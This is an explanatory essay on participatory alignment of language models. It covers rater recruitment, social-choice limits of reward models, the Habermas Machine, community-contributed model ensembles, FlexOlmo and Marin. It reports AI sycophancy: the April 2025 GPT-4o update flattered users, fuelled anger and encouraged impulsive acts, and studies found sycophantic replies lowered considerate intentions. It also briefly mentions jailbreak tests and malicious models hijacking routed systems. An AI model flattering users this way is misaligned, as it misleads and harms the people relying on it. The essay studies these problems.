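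This covers countries that rating platforms barely reach, but the respondents answered questions about family, work and religion, not about chatbots. They cannot object to the replies a model attributes to them. There is also direct evidence that simulated raters are poor substitutes for individuals. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had GPT-4o simulate real participants and rank four models after reading their conversations. It named the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

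Organisers also have to decide how often to ask. Many of the OpenAI-funded teams found that opinions changed frequently, sometimes from day to day. But when 530 PRISM participants returned after two years for PRISM-X, 92% agreed that their original description of good AI behaviour still reflected what they wanted. General wishes may last longer than opinions on particular policies, so a developer might need to repeat questions about policies much more often.

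### Thumbs-up buttons and GPT-4o

Everyone who uses a product can press its feedback buttons, so developers don't need to recruit raters. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to its underlying model, GPT-4o, that made the chatbot flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy.

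OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The weight given to each signal can decide which answer gets the higher total score. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one half a point higher. With equal weights, the frank answer leads by half a point, but if the thumbs signal counts three times as much, the flattering answer leads by the same margin.

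OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update combined the thumbs signal with changes to how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates their effects, so the thumbs signal probably contributed but has not been shown to be the sole cause.

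Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, as a quick partial fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback probably helped cause the problem, and it also helped reveal it. Unlike a thumbs-up, which applies to a single answer, a complaint can describe how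 the chatbot behaves in general.

### Approval now and approval later

Ratings can mislead a developer even when people give them in good faith. People can like an answer when they read it and regret it later. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may press thumbs-up on a reply that says they were right, then find that its advice made the quarrel worse. People also rate one reply at a time, so they may not notice that the chatbot agrees with everything they say.

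*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on sycophantic answers with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, even though these answers made them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

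Feedback from real conversations is more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Claude and found that conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When a conversation had actually distorted someone's value judgments or actions, approval was well below average, which suggests regret. When it had distorted their beliefs about reality, approval stayed above average, presumably because they did not know their beliefs were false.

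A more diverse group of raters does not remove the problem. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one Llama model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each person. Returning participants preferred both to the original. But an AI grader rated the trained models half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, and also more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, even after the researchers accounted for length. The increase in ratings was larger for specific, tailored answers, so people were also rewarding something useful.

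The way developers collect ratings also seems to affect how much raters favour agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website compare models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Agreement was often appropriate, because the user was right. The datasets differed most when users made a moral claim that the grader considered wrong. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

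This weakens the idea that people simply want flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's raters may think more about values than visitors to Chatbot Arena, who may choose what they personally like. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and some of these researchers also helped build Community Alignment. Even a small preference for agreement can matter, because reinforcement learning may magnify it.

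After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give its expert testers' impressions more weight, invite some volunteers to try updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

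These measures give the company's staff more power to overrule the public's ratings. That is reasonable when the ratings reward flattery, but users have no say in when staff overrule them. In the first account, OpenAI also said it was exploring broader, democratic feedback on ChatGPT's default behaviour. In its collective alignment study a few months later, participants' written explanations gave some of the reasons that a thumbs-up leaves out.

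## Combining judgments that conflict

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, even when raters disagree about it. Training therefore combines their conflicting judgments in a way that amounts to a voting rule. Developers rarely choose this rule deliberately. Researchers have identified it using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

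### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers usually pool ratings and train the reward model without information about who gave them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, because it affects people's choices but the reward model cannot use it. The paper proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which, with three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last.

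Suppose 51 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49 people rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins comfortably, although a majority prefers A to B.

A reward model reaches the same result without counting points. Among these 100 people, A would win 51% of its comparisons with the other two answers, B 74.5% and C 24.5%. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.7 for B, 0 for A and −0.8 for C. These scores imply that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. The estimate is too high because everyone prefers B to C, and fitting those choices also raises B's score relative to A.

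B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank A last. But B wins only because C is on the list. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49. Whoever selects the candidate answers, as OpenAI did in its collective alignment study, can therefore change the result by adding one that is nobody's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If 48 of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 101 and A would win.

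A hypothetical example from the same paper shows what can happen when comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on comparisons made by mostly high-income students. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares most students a small inconvenience but deprives the others of information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average satisfaction from such comparisons, however many there are.

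The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real projects meet these conditions only roughly. Raters compare answers that some model wrote, they see most pairs only once or a few times, and the reward model estimates the scores of new answers from similar ones. The reward model is therefore unlikely to reproduce the exact Borda order, but it still combines different people's choices into one score.

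Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related problem in HH-RLHF, where raters judged some answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of rating.

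Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. When they judged answers by the low end of that range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Using the low end could be a political drawback, however, because it penalises any answer that divides raters, including one that a minority values highly.

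### Arrow's theorem

Replacing Borda count with another rule would solve some of these problems and create others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least two voters and three options, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
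- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Borda count fails the third condition, since adding C reversed the order of A and B. Majority votes on each pair satisfy that condition but can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three people rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another.

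The theorem applies fairly directly to a single default model trained on rankings, but developers have two ways around it. They can collect ratings that show how strongly people feel, as PRISM did with its sliders, although one person's 80 out of 100 may mean the same as another's 60. They can also let the chatbot give different people different answers, whereas a parliament usually has to pass one law for everyone. The theorem also doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) accepts that no method is perfect but argues that some are better than majority voting at producing compromises.

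### When the answer everyone prefers gets the lower score

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested common reward-learning methods against two modest requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers answer A to answer B, A gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a single ranking, the scores follow it. In the example with 100 people, the majority's ranking is A, B, C, so the Borda order of B, A, C breaks the second requirement.

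They studied linear reward models, which describe each answer by a fixed list of features, such as length or politeness, and score it with a weighted sum of those features. With these models, Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods can violate both requirements. The failure of Pareto optimality is especially surprising because every standard voting method satisfies it in ordinary elections.

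A linear model can get a comparison wrong even when every rater agrees, because it cannot set each answer's score separately. Changing the weight on one feature changes the scores of every answer that has it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains that comparisons that are common or involve very different answers have the most influence on training. Misjudging a comparison between two nearly identical answers adds little to the total penalty, even if the raters are unanimous.

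Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to written principles by treating each principle as a voter. An answer could then earn a higher reward than its rival despite being less helpful and more toxic. More flexible reward models do not rule this out. The researchers found counterexamples for polynomial formulas of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. The polynomial counterexamples use more answers as the degree rises, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

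The proofs show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. They also assume fixed features, whereas a real reward model is usually a large neural network that adjusts its features during training. According to Ge and colleagues, earlier work found that Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when a reward model can give each answer any score. A very large reward model may come close to this flexibility, at least for answers similar to those in its training data.

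One possible repair, designed by Ge and colleagues, is a rule that satisfies both requirements, but it combines rankings instead of using the usual process of reducing a penalty. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the usual process and changed the data. In an idealised setting, where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point evenly in every direction, linear models satisfied Pareto optimality under certain further assumptions but could still contradict the majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that broke both requirements less often than Bradley–Terry on artificial and real preference data, but it too covers only linear models.

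### How much satisfaction training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible average satisfaction. They call the worst-case ratio distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction with the trained model

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the possible satisfaction. In their analysis, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers, A and B, according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with s × (value of A − value of B) in place of the difference in scores. The number s sets how reliably people choose what they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is not the training penalty β mentioned earlier.) If s is 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses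 A about 99% of the time. If the values differ by only 0.2, they choose the answer they value more 73% of the time.

Suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. If s is 5, every answer, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with any other. Yet A's average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If each person makes only one comparison, the data contain no sign that A is special, and no algorithm can reliably find it. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example are in a similar position.

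This limits what any method can guarantee. When each person makes one comparison, the lowest possible distortion is:

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = 5 this is about 2.5. RLHF does worse, with a guarantee between 2.5 and 6.4 if nothing limits how far training can move the model. Several comparisons from each person would in principle show that the same people keep choosing A, but RLHF does not use these patterns.

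With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. In the proof, almost all the comparisons involve an answer the model hardly ever gives. The scores then mostly measure how well other answers do against that one, and they can reverse the order of the two answers the model chooses between. A developer who collects ratings of its own model's answers may avoid this problem. The risk seems greater with public datasets such as PRISM, which contain answers from other companies' models.

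An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, even with unrepresentative comparisons. It looks for a mix of answers that, on average, wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix within the permitted distance of the original model, rather than scoring each answer separately. But a good guarantee on average satisfaction does not protect minorities. In the example with 51 and 49 people, Nash learning would always choose A if training could move the model freely, because A narrowly beats both rivals. The 49 people would then get the answer they ranked last.

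All these bounds assume that everyone chooses with the same reliability and that the model can learn the best answer to each request separately. They describe worst cases rather than losses measured in any chatbot.

### Alternatives to a single average

In an earlier example, 73 of 100 raters preferred a religious reply to a message about grief and 27 preferred a secular one. A model trained in the standard way tends to give nearly everyone the religious reply. Developers could instead train it on one of four objectives that each treat the 27 differently.

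**Protect the worst-off group.** *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward model cannot represent diverse preferences. Its method estimates a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Suppose the religious reply has a satisfaction score of 0.9 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority, while a more neutral reply scores 0.5 for everyone. This objective chooses the neutral reply, although average satisfaction falls from 0.74 to 0.5. Group size does not matter, so the method, like group-aware consensus, gives even a tiny group great influence, and the results depend heavily on who defines the groups. The experiments used two small models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

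When judgments conflict, a model can **show a range of reasonable answers**. For example, one reply could offer both religious and secular comfort. This works well for questions about values, but it makes answers longer, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. It also fails when the model must choose between actions, such as whether or not to send an email.

The 2025 project Generative Social Choice used GPT-4 to write a short list of statements representing a population, so that any large enough group with similar views gets a statement it supports. Lazar and Manuali (*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, 2024) note that 84% of participants thought their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". A chatbot could use such a list to decide which views to include, but the project tested people's opinions of the statements, not a model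 trained on them.

**Matching the population's distribution** would mean that the chatbot gives the religious reply 73% of the time and the secular one 27% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it serves individual users poorly. If users have the same preferences as the raters and the chatbot picks at random in these proportions, it would match the user's preference in about 61% of conversations (0.73² + 0.27²). Always giving the religious reply would match it in 73%. On factual questions, the method would also reproduce common mistakes in proportion to how many people make them.

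With **separate models or settings**, each user could choose a religious or secular version, or the chatbot could learn their preference. In principle, all 100 people would then get the reply they want. PRISM-X is only weak evidence for this approach, because returning participants preferred both the personalised and the pooled model to the original. The national models built by Agarwal and colleagues are better evidence, because people found them more typical of their own countries.

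Separate versions cost more to build and test, and people do not fit neatly into groups. Separate versions also cannot settle conflicts over how a model treats other people. A religious minority may care less about its own chatbot than about what other people's chatbots say about the minority. Modular systems can keep a model for each community, but some rules would still have to apply to every model.

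### The Inclusive.AI experiment

Voting rules also affect whether people think a process is fair. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, using a website called Inclusive.AI. They recruited 114 US residents who used generative AI and paid each $30. Participants discussed GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, first with an AI and then in a group. They then had 48 hours to vote on four options for future models: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

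Everyone voted by dividing tokens among the options. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups of 27 to 30, which differed in two ways:

- **Voting method.** In weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. In quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens, so four tokens bought two votes and 100 bought ten.
- **Voting power.** Either everyone had the same number of tokens, or a fifth of the participants held 80% of them, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

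Quadratic voting can reduce an advantage in tokens. In the unequal groups, each privileged participant had 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. If everyone put all their tokens on one option, a privileged participant would have four times as many quadratic votes as an ordinary one, and the privileged fifth would control half of the votes despite holding 80% of the tokens.

In the experiment, the rules made little visible difference to what people chose. In all four groups, participants on average gave the largest share of their tokens to more specific facts (33% to 43%) and the second largest to analysing emotions (24% to 31%). The gap between these two options was smallest under quadratic voting with unequal power. These averages count each person equally, however many tokens they had, so they are not the final vote totals. The paper's abstract states that voting methods significantly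 influence outcomes, but its clearest results concern people's opinions of the process.

Participants with equal power rated political equality about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. Quadratic voting and equal power were each associated with less concern about unexpected results. But average ratings of the voting process were similar in all four groups, and the group with quadratic voting and unequal power gave the highest (4.17 out of 5). With so few people per group and so many survey questions, some differences may be due to chance. About half of the participants were Democrats and 22% were Republicans. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the vote, and no developer had agreed to do so.

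### Counting preferences or reaching a judgment together

All the rules so far start from the preferences people already have. Supporters of deliberation think people should first hear one another's reasons, because they may change their minds or find an option nobody had proposed. Voting can include millions of people on equal terms but requires no discussion, while a citizens' assembly gives people time to think but has room for only a few. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models could reduce this trade-off.

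Their main example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps small groups find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on their written opinion.
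4. The software combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method and selects the leading statements.
5. People rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each person writes a criticism of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and many moved closer to a shared view. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements. According to Tessler and colleagues, the first statements represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minority views extra weight.

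The Habermas Machine still requires someone to choose a voting rule. Further tests showed that the simulated election contributed most to people's support for the statements. The rule also affects which option wins. The Schulze method always selects an option that beats every other by a majority, if there is one, so in the example with 51 and 49 people it would choose A, whereas a standard reward model would favour B. Tessler and colleagues see the separate voting step as an advantage because organisers can replace the rule, for instance to give minorities more influence.

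Critics question whether this is deliberation at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. Participants also write to a machine instead of answering one another, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine gives them no information about the subject. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people may endorse some machine-written statements because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. They also argue that someone who loses an ordinary vote can check the count but cannot check how a language model arrived at its wording. The Habermas Machine partly addresses this by letting people vote on the final statements, but they can choose only from what the machine has written.

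If developers use the method to train a chatbot, agreement on a text does not determine how the chatbot will behave. People can support the same statement and still disagree about how to apply it, as with the principles that Huang and colleagues gathered. The same disagreement arises when the AI judge in Constitutional AI has to choose between two actual answers. Hollender and Kraiczy's result implies that even if the judge applied every principle correctly, the reward model could still prefer an answer that all the principles reject.

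People could instead discuss and rate actual answers, first while drafting the principles and again after training. They would then see where they had agreed on the wording of a principle but not on the answers it should produce. This would take far longer than 15 minutes per question. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments didn't have to do it because their groups' statements were not used to train a chatbot.

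## Models and experiments contributed by communities

Groups that disagree about how a chatbot should behave can each train their own model, and software can combine the models into a larger system. Peter and Devlin argue that communities should align models for particular uses, because no single set of preferences can represent everyone. Their two examples, a chatbot that advises voters and one that plays a character in a video game, need very different rules. They also complain that participants in earlier projects, including PRISM and the public constitution that Huang and colleagues tested, gave their views but had no power over the final model. A group that trains its own model controls its part of the system, but not how the organisers combine the parts.

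### Routing, text exchange and merging

Suppose a tenants' union, a nurses' association and a group of Swahili speakers have each contributed a model. A mother asks in Swahili whether mould in her rented flat could be causing her son's cough, and whether the landlord has to remove it.

With routing, only one model answers. Each contributor describes their model's purpose in a sentence or two, and a language model reads the question alongside these descriptions and picks the most suitable model. If it picks the nurses' model, the mother may learn about the cough but not about the landlord's duties. Engineers can also score every model's answers to practice questions and use the scores to train a router to predict which model will do best. In another version, the software chooses again after every 100 tokens, so one model could write about the cough and another about the landlord.

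The models can instead exchange text. Each writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a final model combines the revisions. Some versions also train the models, so contributors must let the organisers alter the models' weights. In Sparta alignment, two models answer the same request, the other models judge the answers, and engineers train all the models on the winning and losing answers.

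Model merging combines the weights of several models directly. In a method called greedy soup, engineers rank the models on practice questions, start with the best one and average its weights with those of the next. They keep the average only if the score improves, and continue down the list. Model swarms, a more elaborate method, repeatedly moves each model's weights towards the combinations that have scored best so far. The models must share an architecture, because otherwise their weights can't be matched.

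| Way of combining | What a contributor supplies | Model calls per question, with 32 models |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A working model of any design and a short description | 1 to 10 |
| Text exchange | A working model that follows instructions and, in some versions, permission to retrain it | 32 to 65 for most methods, 1 for Sparta alignment |
| Merging | Weights in a shared architecture, or a model that engineers can copy into one | 1 |

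### Sixty-one models from researchers

Feng and colleagues tested 14 existing methods of these three kinds. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they approached 236 researchers and obtained 61 models from 28 institutions. Contributors filled in a short form naming and describing a model they had already released. Each model had to have fewer than 10 billion weights and be a specialised version of a major open-weight model. The team kept the 32 models that did best on a separate set of questions and built systems from the top 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

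They compared these systems on 15 tests with models from about the same period, including the largest Llama 3.1, whose 405 billion weights are 2.38 times as many as the 32 models have together. The most successful systems beat the strongest comparison model by up to 15.42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.09% to 21.13%. This is a relative gain averaged over five areas, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%. The gains varied greatly between areas:

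| Area | Best combined system | Strongest comparison model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 81.3% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| Reasoning | 79.7% | 75.7% | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 37.0% | 34.8% | 6.3% |
| Safety | 69.0% | 56.6% | 21.9% |
| Following instructions (reward-model score) | 12.22 | 8.36 | 46.2% |

These gains average 16.6%, slightly above the published figure, and most of that comes from the last two rows. The 46% gain is hard to interpret because reward-model scores usually have no meaningful zero. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the difference unchanged but reduce the gain to 21%. Without that row, the average is 9.2%. Four other AI judges also mostly preferred the combined system's responses, so the improvement is probably real. Choosing the best of 14 methods in each area after seeing the scores also makes the combined systems look somewhat better than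 they are, although one method, model swarms, scored highest in three of the five areas.

The combined systems also solved more than 15% of the problems that all 32 models had failed individually. Giving the best single model 32 attempts added only 0.8% to 3.7%, depending on the test.

### Larger pools and routing

On average, performance rose by 28.78% as the pool grew from two models to 32. Routing was the exception and sometimes got worse, because the right model became harder to find. Feng and colleagues tried two other selection methods to fix this. One passed each question along a line of models until one gave an answer with high confidence, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 53.7% with two models to 38.2% with 32. The other compared the confidence of all the models. It held up better, but it used only 6 to 21 of the 32 models on any one test, so a contributor's model could be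 in the pool without affecting any answers.

Routing still suits a small pool of models with clear specialities. When the researchers added a coding specialist to three other models, routing's scores on coding tests improved more than those of the other methods. But a malicious model can easily control the output, because routing doesn't check the chosen model's answer against the others' answers.

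Among the top 16 models, the researchers found no consistent link between a model's own test scores and how much it helped the group. This is encouraging for a community with a modest model, but it also casts doubt on the selection process. The team had dropped 29 of the 61 models for their individual scores, and some of them might have been useful in combination.

### Cultures and values

Two of the tests are more directly relevant to participation. CulturalBench contains questions about everyday customs around the world, such as food and greetings, and these often have more than one right answer. The best combined system scored 68.6%, against 64.8% for DeepSeek-V2, the stronger of the two large comparison models. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model reads a description of a situation and judges whether a particular value supports or opposes what someone is doing. Model swarms scored 77.3% on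 this test and Llama 3.1 scored 56.3%, not far above the 50.5% a model would get by always giving the more common answer. Feng and colleagues report improvements of up to 21.58% in representing human diversity, which matches the average of the relative gains on these two tests (5.9% and 37.3%).

These scores measure whether a system recognises cultures and values, not whether any community's values guide its behaviour. A language model wrote the values in Value Kaleidoscope, so they did not come from people in the situations described.

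To separate the effect of diversity from that of the number of models, the researchers compared pools of eight models. Results improved by 18.0% when the models came from eight institutions instead of one, and by 18.8% when six of the eight came from outside the United States instead of none. The models in these pools may also have differed in quality. When the team measured diversity by how differently the models answered open-ended questions, the most diverse pool beat the least diverse by only 3.8%. Different backgrounds seem to help, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from different opinions and how much from different technical skills.

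The contributors were all academic researchers, who took part by agreeing to let the project use models they had already released. Of the 61 models, 47 started from Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.1. Feng and colleagues assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they say the project did not include collective governance.

In a blind comparison, 30 paid judges with no link to the project preferred the combined system's answer 70.8% of the time and the answer from a contributor's own model 10.9% of the time. Contributors may therefore have a practical reason to join even without a vote.

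### Copies, costs and newer rivals

The merging results come from copies of the contributed models. Because the originals had different architectures, the researchers had each one answer 12,325 questions from the tests' training sets, then trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate its answers. Through this process, called distillation, a copy can learn only what appears in the original's answers. If none of the questions concerned tenancy law, a copy of the tenants' union's model would learn little about it.

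Merging takes little computation per question because only one model answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that it needs about a 76th of what Llama 3.1 does, but they base this on the contributors' average of 5.32 billion weights. For a 7-billion-weight copy, the figure would be closer to a 58th. Exchanging text can take far more computation. With 32 models, the version in which every model revises its answer needs 65 calls per question. It used more than ten times the computation of Llama 3.1 and did no better on average.

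The methods also need some training or searching before anyone can use the system, often with practice questions from the same tests. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 further on the tests' training sets, which are separate from the questions used for scoring. It improved in four of the five areas but stayed behind the best combined system in all five.

The combined systems did less well against newer models. The best of them outperformed four more recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on five of the 15 tests, mainly ones involving factual recall, safety and open-ended requests. The newer models led on mathematics and other demanding reasoning. Feng and colleagues expect that newer contributed models would keep combined systems close to the frontier, but have not tested this.

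### FlexOlmo and components that can be withdrawn

A contributor can leave a routed system at any time, since the router simply stops calling their model. Leaving is messier when engineers have trained the other models on its answers or judgments, because those models may keep what they learned. FlexOlmo offers a cleaner separation. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organisations such as hospitals that cannot share their data but might share something trained on it:

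1. An organiser trains a model on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's feedforward layers, which process one token at a time, and trains the duplicates on its own text. The public layers stay unchanged alongside them, so the new component learns to work with the public model and, indirectly, with everyone else's components.
3. The owner also produces a list of numbers, **r**, that describes the kind of text its component handles.
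4. The owner sends the component and the list to the organiser, but never the text.
5. At each layer, the combined model compares the current token's internal representation, **x**, with every list. Component *i* gets the score **r***ᵢ* · **x** + *bᵢ*, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The four highest-scoring components process the token.

The number *bᵢ* is negative, so the model ranks a component above the public one only when that component is a clearly better match. Without this adjustment, the model would choose poorly among components that were not trained together. To withdraw a component, the organiser deletes it and its list, without retraining the model. Removing a text from an ordinary model's pretraining data can mean repeating weeks of work.

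The researchers trained the public model, with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens and added seven components for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. With these components, its average score across 31 tests rose from 42.4 to 52.4, compared with 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. This is a relative gain of about 24%. The paper's abstract reports 41%, but may use a different calculation. Mathematics improved most, from 8.2 to 48.5.

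In a smaller version with four datasets, FlexOlmo kept the data apart and averaged 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5, moderately higher than FlexOlmo, with twice as much. When the researchers removed the news component from the full model, it got worse at writing news, but its results on other tests changed little.

A component can still reveal some of its owner's text. Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations per document. The model produced near copies of 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for the public model and 1.6% for a separate model trained on the same mathematics data. For sensitive text, they recommend differential privacy, a training method that sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about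 a single document.

Shi and colleagues assembled all seven "closed" datasets themselves from text they could obtain, so no outside owner took part in this experiment. Owners can also withdraw only a whole component, so a hospital would have to retrain its component to remove one patient's record. If the organiser publishes the weights, as this team did, people who have already downloaded a component can keep using it after its owner withdraws it.

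FlexOlmo suits large institutions much better than small communities. Each component was trained on 50 billion tokens, about 1,500 times the estimated size of OpenAssistant's whole dataset. Many organisations could afford the computing, which would cost around $3,700, judging by the time the public model took and the hourly price used earlier.

### Marin: proposing an experiment

Communities can also help build a single model by proposing the experiments that shape it. The main example is Marin, a project started at Stanford University. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares the whole process of making a model. The project's records include failed experiments as well as successful ones.

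Suppose a programmer suspects that adding more Swahili text would improve a model's Swahili without harming its English. Under Marin's contribution rules, the proposal would go through these steps:

1. She opens a public page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. She describes the change, the size of the test models and how she will measure success, and predicts the result in advance.
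2. She submits code for the experiment, with a tiny trial that runs on one graphics card and an estimate of what the full version would cost.
3. Reviewers check the code and the results of the trial.
4. If they approve, the full experiment runs, and anyone can follow its progress online.
5. The results and analysis go on the original page.

The advance prediction makes it harder to present a lucky result as expected. Outsiders can also see why the project made its choices, because Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to its records and conclusion. In one experiment, the project compared ways of splitting text into tokens and chose Llama 3's. Few of the projects described so far let contributors trace an idea this closely.

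Marin's rules provide for contributions to be reviewed but not voted on. The maintainers say they are unlikely to accept small stylistic changes or speculative rewrites not tied to an agreed problem, and they advise newcomers to ask first. They accept work done with AI coding agents but not changes that an agent produced in one attempt, since these take longer to review than to make. They also expect an AI agent to help enforce the rules one day.

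### Who runs Marin's machines

Google supplies much of Marin's computing power through its own AI chips, called TPUs. Some are preemptible, meaning Google can take them back at short notice. The available machines also affected the training settings. During one run, Marin changed the number of passages per step to 7,680 because it had three groups of chips and needed a number divisible by three, then returned to 8,192 after moving to different machines. Contributors can propose experiments, but they depend on Google for the chips and on Marin's staff for permission to use them.

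That run produced Marin 32B, a model with 32 billion weights. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the run going on most days. Early on, the model's prediction error repeatedly jumped. Some outsiders told the team that the run was doomed, some were unsure, and others thought the jumps were acceptable. Open development gave the team more advice, but its engineers still had to decide which to follow.

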